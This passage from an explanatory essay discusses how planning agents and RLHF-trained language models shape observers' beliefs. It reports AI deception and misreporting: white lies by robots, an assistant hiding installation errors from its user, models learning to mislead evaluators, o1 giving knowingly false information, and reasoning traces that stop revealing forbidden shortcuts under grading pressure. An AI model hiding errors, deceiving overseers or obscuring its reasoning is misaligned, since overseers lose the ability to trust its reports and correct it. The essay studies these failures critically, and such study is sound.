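The same problem affects the explicability studies described earlier. To build the observer's model of a self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues asked drivers how such a car should behave, and "should" can mean either what it will probably do or what it ought to do. Similarly, if the researchers' delivery robot puts a drink and an electronic device on one tray, an observer who calls this inexplicable may have expected it but be worried about a spill.

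People complained about the most predictable robot in Fisac and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence that a robot's motion can be predictable without being helpful. The ratings in the tea-making study by Dragan and colleagues suggest that people can also confuse the two, calling a motion expected because it helped them.

A safer way to measure expectations is to stop the plan partway and have people predict what comes next, as Fisac and colleagues did. Ratings of finished plans are still useful for designing a robot that people like. A planner trained on these ratings will tend to avoid behaviour that people dislike, even if they expected it.

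### Planning for several possible observers

If the agent doesn't know what kind of observer it faces, it can compare its routes under several observer models. The table shows P(A) after four steps on three routes, with β = 0.25 and equal priors unless the first column gives other values.

| Observer | Left first | Up the middle | Up column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the planner assumes | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
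| β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Also considers (0,4) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 90% sure of A at the start | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

An agent that wants to be understood should go left first, whichever of these observers is watching. An agent that wants to suggest B will succeed on column 5 with any of the first four observers, but will waste two steps with the fifth observer.

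Whether it should take that risk depends on how it weighs the possibilities. In the barrier example, suppose the observer is the one in the last row with probability q and otherwise the one in the first row. Column 5 then takes 14 + 10q steps on average and the middle takes 17 + 5q, so column 5 is better when q is below 0.6. A planner that prepares for the worst case compares 24 steps with 22 and takes the middle, even if q is tiny.

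Planning for the worst case can therefore mean designing the whole plan around one observer who is almost impossible to fool. Averaging avoids this but needs a probability for each kind of observer. Neither approach helps if the real observer isn't in the set. For example, Bernardini objects that an observer can learn Keren and colleagues' strategy from several runs. A set of observers who are all seeing the agent for the first time would not include this one.

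### Watching how the observer reacts

The agent can also check its predictions as it goes. Suppose it has taken four steps left and, under its first model of the observer, expects him to give A a probability of 0.88, but he walks toward B to meet it. The agent had given a 10% chance to a second model, in which he started out 90% sure of B and would now give A a probability of 0.45. If his probability of walking toward a goal equals his belief in that goal, his move has a probability of 0.12 under the first model and 0.55 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the second model is right rises from 10% to 34%.

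The adaptive robots in the hallway similarly used the person's movements to choose a side, so they didn't have to know in advance which side each person preferred. But this works only if the observer reacts visibly and early enough for the agent to change its plan, so it wouldn't work with a man who sits still at his table.

The agent also can't tell from a surprising reaction what is wrong with its model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an observer who finds that none of his models fits may form a new one that the agent never considered, and the agent would have to work out what it is over many encounters. Until then, its measure of his surprise may also be misleading. They mention a hypothesis that people are less surprised the second time an agent does something inexplicable, partly because they have found an explanation for it.

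### Mistakes by helpers and by deceivers

Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, write that deceptions are likely to succeed more often when the deceiver has a better model of the opponent's perceived reality. Helpers also need a good model, but it is usually easier for them to get one because they can ask the observer what he thinks, and he has a reason to answer honestly. Savas and colleagues suggest learning the observer's cost function from demonstrations when he is cooperative. A deceiver that asks the observer where he thinks it is going may reveal that it is trying to deceive him.

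A deceiver also tends to have less room for error. If a legible plan raises P(A) to 0.7 instead of 0.9, the observer will probably still prepare for the right door. A plan that points to a false goal achieves little unless the observer comes to think that goal is the most likely one, and in the barrier example a failed attempt still adds steps. An agent that only wants to hide its goal is better off, because going up the middle reveals nothing about the goal, whatever the value of β.

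But a helper's mistake can do more harm when the observer acts quickly. A pedestrian who misreads a robot may step into its path before he can ask. The wet-floor example is a particularly bad case for a helper, because the observer trusts the agent and has no reason to question what he infers from its detour. One sentence about the water would correct him, but an agent that assumes he has the same map won't say it.

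## Good impressions and true transparency in AI agents

An agent with an accurate model of its observer can predict what the observer will believe, but whether it aims for that belief to be true depends on its objective. An impression objective rewards a particular belief, true or not, while a transparency objective rewards true beliefs that would have been different if the agent had been different.

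Let θ be some fact about the agent that the observer doesn't know, such as its goal, and let P(θ) be the share of agents for which θ holds. If such an agent behaves in the way π_θ, the observer then gives any claim x the probability b(x | π_θ). The two objectives are

Impression = Σ P(θ) · b(x* | π_θ)

Transparency = Σ P(θ) · b(θ | π_θ)

In the first, the belief to be promoted is x* for every agent, while in the second, the belief that counts depends on the agent.

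Suppose that half the agents on the two-goal grid are going to A and half to B, and that the observer is naive, with equal priors and β = 0.25. The table shows both scores after four steps.

| What the agents do | Impression that the goal is A | Transparency about the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those going to A walk left, those going to B walk right | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| All walk left | 0.88 | 0.50 |
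| All walk up | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Those going to A walk right, those going to B walk left | 0.50 | 0.12 |

When all the agents walk left, the observer is fairly sure the goal is A, but he is right no more often than if he had not watched them. In the last row, his belief does depend on the agent's goal, but he favours the wrong one. A strategic observer who knew about this pattern would always get the goal right. Transparency therefore requires both behaviour that varies with the facts and an observer who can interpret it correctly.

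An agent going to A takes the same four steps in the first two rows, so its plan alone can't show whether it is transparent. That also depends on what an agent going to B would have done.

### Two agents that behave exactly as expected

Suppose 90% of the people who walk to door A are couriers, who always take the left-first route, and 10% are thieves. The man at the table expects anyone going to A to take this route, and he approves of those who do. He knows how common thieves are and how often they take it.

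| Thieves who take the expected route | Average approval | P(courier) after the expected route | Transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row he approves of everyone and learns nothing, so his probability for "courier" stays at 0.90, and the transparency score of 0.82 is what he would get by relying on his prior. In the last row he approves of fewer people but can identify every thief.

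Because the couriers' approval is already as high as it can be, a designer could raise the average only by teaching the thieves to walk like couriers. Approval would then no longer help an observer tell couriers from thieves, which is what made it useful.

### The test applied to each kind of plan

For any plan, we can ask what the observer would have believed if the agent had been different. In the table, we assume that the other agent would have used the same kind of plan.

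| Plan | If the agent had been different | What the observer can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legible | It would have shown its other goal. | The goal |
| Explicable | It would still have done what he expects. | Nothing about the difference |
| Predictable | Its early steps would have pointed to a different continuation. | The next steps, though not their purpose |
| Obfuscating | It would have looked much the same. | Little or nothing about the goal |
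| Deceptive | It would have hidden its other goal too. | Nothing, or something false |

An inexplicable plan can be more transparent than an explicable one. This is the most awkward of the results, because people usually count explicable plans among the helpful ones. In the wet-floor example, an agent that cares enough about the observer's surprise walks straight to A whether the floor is dry or wet, so the observer believes it is dry in both cases. If the agent went around the wet floor without explanation, the observer would be puzzled but would have a reason to ask why.

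Legible plans pass only for the property they are designed to show. Sreedharan and colleagues define legibility for one chosen parameter of the agent's model, such as its goal. A courier and a thief who both take the left-first route to A are equally legible about their destination, since each raises P(A) to 0.88, but the man learns nothing about their intentions. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that confidence in the right parameter can help people trust that the agent will achieve what they want. That trust is a risk if it spreads to properties the plan never revealed. For example, a man who correctly guessed "door A" three times in a row may feel that he knows the agent well.

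The goal the observer infers may also be only a stand-in for the agent's real one. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the observer's candidate goals need not include the real goal, as long as it corresponds to one of them. He may correctly infer that the woman is heading for door A without knowing that she has come to inspect its lock.

### The case for white lies

The agent's walk through the water is what Sreedharan and colleagues called a white lie. They give two reasons for meeting people's expectations. Surprises make joint work less fluent, and interpretable behaviour may matter for safety when the human is acting in the same space. If the man is carrying a tray across the hall, an agent that suddenly steps to the right could collide with him.

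This is a good argument for moving predictably, but it doesn't justify the false belief. The man can avoid a collision if he knows where the agent will walk, whatever he believes about the floor. If he thinks the floor is dry and later crosses row 4, he may slip. The agent could have told him its route in advance, even without explaining it. Such a white lie is harmless only as long as nobody acts on the false belief it preserves, and the agent often can't know whether anyone will.

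In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that people think some white lies help hold society together, but that it isn't clear whether we want AI agents to tell them. They add that an agent that lies for the good of the team may be mistaken because of a faulty sensor or something it overlooked, and its human partner may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong. Lying is also harder for a planner, which has far more possibilities to search because a lie can change the observer's model in any way, whereas a truthful explanation can only draw on the agent's own model.

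### When may an AI agent lie?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, put this question to 147 people recruited online. They described two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake and asked how acceptable each of these actions would be:

- One teammate falsely reports that an area has been searched, so that the other will go elsewhere.
- One teammate has taken a roundabout route because of rubble in several places, and explains it with a single false statement about a blocked door.
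- One teammate says nothing but blocks the other's path. The other then has to unlock a door that the first also wants to use, and walks farther as a result.

Of the participants, 49 imagined doing this to a human teammate and 48 to a robot. The other 50 judged a robot that did it to a human.

In all three groups, people tended to be clearly for or against the deception. They split about equally over the false report about the searched area, whoever told it. They were more willing to accept the false explanation, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. Support disappeared when they heard that the teammate would probably find out afterwards, except where the teammate was a robot. People drew little distinction between a human and a robot misleading a human.

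The most popular option was an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it. Such an explanation describes the building accurately but doesn't reliably show how the agent decides, so it would fail a test of whether the agent's reasoning is transparent.

This is weak support for lying robots. In the questions, the action helped the team, so people judged only lies that worked, and nobody had to imagine being the misled human. Support fell when the teammate would find out, which suggests that some people accepted the lie mainly because it would stay hidden.

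*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a longer earlier version, compares such lies with those that doctors tell patients, including placebos. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, but doctors and patients now support this less than they once did. Some ethicists allow placebos only if the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs a prescription. A placebo works because the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust declines once people know that doctors prescribe placebos.

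The same would happen to a robot that told white lies as a policy. If it says "the door is blocked" whenever that is convenient, its teammates will learn to ignore the statement, even when the door really is blocked. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also question whether people could consent in advance to being deceived for the greater good, and note that human-robot teams lack the well-understood roles of doctor and patient.

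*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* looks at negotiation, where the permissibility of a lie depends largely on whether one party has invited the other's trust. Cultures differ on when a negotiator invites trust, so a system trained in one culture may misjudge this in another. The same criterion separates some of the earlier examples. A convoy that takes a misleading route has not invited the assassin's trust, but a robot on a rescue team invites trust by being on the team.

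### Deception with and without intent

So far, "deception" has referred to plans that an agent chose in order to hide its goal. Some definitions explicitly require this intention. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that Ward and colleagues (2023) do so in a definition based on structural causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions and events affect one another.

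*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) counts an agent as intending an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed. In the paper's example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker can see only whether the defender stands his ground or retreats. The defender always stands his ground, so the attacker never attacks. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the defender would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak. He therefore intends to keep the attacker away by standing his ground.

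On the two-goal grid, the test separates two agents that take the same route up column 5 to A. The first takes it to suggest that its goal is B. It would take a shorter route if the observer were going to believe that anyway, so it intends the false belief. The second takes the route because of the water and would do so whatever the observer believed. Both agents leave the observer with P(B) = 0.62, and he can't tell them apart.

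The test gives a less expected answer for the white lie. If the observer were certain to keep believing the floor was dry, the agent would still walk through the water, because a detour would still surprise him. It would change its route only if he were guaranteed not to be surprised. On this reading, the agent intends to avoid surprising him, and the false belief is a side effect. A definition of deception that requires an intended false belief would therefore exclude the white lie, although the observer is just as wrong about the floor.

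Other definitions depend on what shaped the behaviour or on its effects. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation for truth. The paper distinguishes honest systems, which don't assert what they don't believe, from truthful ones, which mostly avoid stating falsehoods. An honest system with a faulty map could still tell the man that the floor was dry, while a truthful one would have to take some care to check. Neither standard covers an agent that walks through the water in silence. But the man can ask a truthful agent whether the floor is dry, and *Truthful AI* suggests such follow-up questions for finding out whether an earlier statement was misleading.

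Intent matters for deciding whether to blame someone, but the effect of an agent's behavior on an observer's beliefs matters more when he has to decide how far to rely on the agent.

### When training rewards approval

A system can acquire an impression objective without anyone programming it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people can't see everything that matters, the training rewards outputs that look good to them.

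Lang and colleagues analysed this mathematically. The person sees only a signal O(s) of what really happened, s, and forms a belief B about what it could have been. If G is the true value of each course of events, the training rewards

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum covers every course of events s′ that the person thinks possible. This is how good the events look to someone with that belief.

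One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log its user reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0. An empty log means that the assistant either did nothing or hid a failure. The table shows how good each policy looks to a trusting user, who believes there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, and to a suspicious user, who believes the chance is 90%.

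| Policy | True value | Looks to the trusting user | Looks to the suspicious user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The assistant learns from user feedback to hide errors, unless the user is suspicious enough that the feedback teaches it to show them. With these numbers, the switch comes at a suspicion of about 83%, so feedback from a moderately wary user still teaches the assistant to hide errors.

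Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation: the person overestimates the policy more than they would overestimate the best policy, which makes the policy look better. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to keep the person from underestimating it. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user suspects that the assistant skipped it, training can lead the assistant to print a long log showing that the installation succeeded. The user is worse off overall because he would rather not have had to read the log.

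Assuming that the same events always produce the same signal, they prove that training on such feedback leads to at least one of the two failures whenever the policy that looks best isn't the best and the best policy doesn't look best. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

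The person in this model doesn't know the system's policy, meaning how it tends to behave. If he knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the system would on average look as good to him as it is. Real evaluators seldom know the policy, especially while training keeps changing it.

Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning program what the person could see and how he would interpret it. The program then learned the best policy in three of four small simulations, though according to their own theory one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not errors would have been hidden, so the feedback couldn't show how much the person minded the hiding. They also mention mixing in some expensive evaluations in which people see everything, and letting people question the system about what they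 can't see.

### Evaluators who became worse at judging

The theory assumes an idealised evaluator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens with real evaluators. They trained small language models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed two simple tests, similar to the checks people made in a pilot study.

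Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
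| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After the models' training, evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, but most made more errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

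The result for programs partly follows from the setup, since a reward for passing two simple tests can be expected to produce programs that pass simple tests. The result for questions with general preference data is stronger evidence, because developers use such data in practice. Evaluators would probably have caught more of the errors with more time or better tools. The models were also far weaker than today's. Current models can do the tasks better, but they can presumably also produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers. The study therefore shows that the effect can arise without anyone intending it, but not how large it is in current systems.

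The problem may also be hard to detect from a model's internals. One method recognised bad outputs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did little better than chance on these models.

### When the observer can read the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who reads it sees more than the finished answer, which should help with the problem that Lang and colleagues describe. But the overseer also has to ask whether the written reasoning would have been different if the model had been doing something else.

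Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its tasks, and its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 80% of those cases. If the overseer finds no mention, the probability of a shortcut falls from 10% to 2%. Now suppose graders penalise every mention during training, until the reasoning mentions only 10% of the shortcuts. The share of reasoning texts that mention no shortcut rises from 92% to 99%, so the texts look better. But finding no mention now lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 10% to 9%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it.

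This assumes that the model takes shortcuts as often as before. The penalty might also discourage the shortcuts themselves, which would be a real improvement. The overseer can't tell which has happened from the cleaner texts and would have to check the model's actions independently.

Developers can remove the direct pressure by hiding the reasoning from graders, so that no reward depends on how it reads. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be informative. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so a way of writing that earns approval in the answer may spread to the reasoning. The reasoning could also be true but play no part in the decision, like the popular explanation in the rescue survey. Lang and colleagues leave out systems that influence people by reporting on their own work, so their theorem doesn't settle these questions.

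### How far the comparison with planners goes

A language model trained on approval and a planner whose objective depends on an observer's beliefs have the same basic problem. Each is selected for how its behaviour affects an observer with incomplete information, and it can achieve that effect whether or not what the observer comes to believe is true. In both cases, changing what the observer sees helps with this problem. It also helps if the observer knows how different kinds of agents behave.

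But a planner consults a model of the observer before it acts, whereas a trained system need not contain such a model. If confident arguments earn approval, training makes them more frequent, whether or not the system represents what the reader will believe. The models in the study by Wen and colleagues learned from a stand-in for human judgement and still misled real people. That doesn't show that they predicted anyone's beliefs, let alone intended to create false ones. Other systems may come closer to doing so. According to Lang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 report on its model o1 shows that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information.

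A planner's designer can read, check and change the one term of the objective that determines whether plans are legible or deceptive. A trained system has no such term to inspect, so its developers have to run experiments to find out what it has learned. The test for intention can help because it refers only to behaviour. If a model gives one answer when it has to earn approval and a different answer when approval is guaranteed, approval was probably part of the reason for the first answer.

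Developers can test for transparency without knowing how the model works inside. They can show evaluators the model's right and wrong answers to the same questions, from before and after training, and compare how often the evaluators accept each kind. If evaluators accept more of both, the model has become more convincing. Only a wider gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would show that evaluators can judge the model better.
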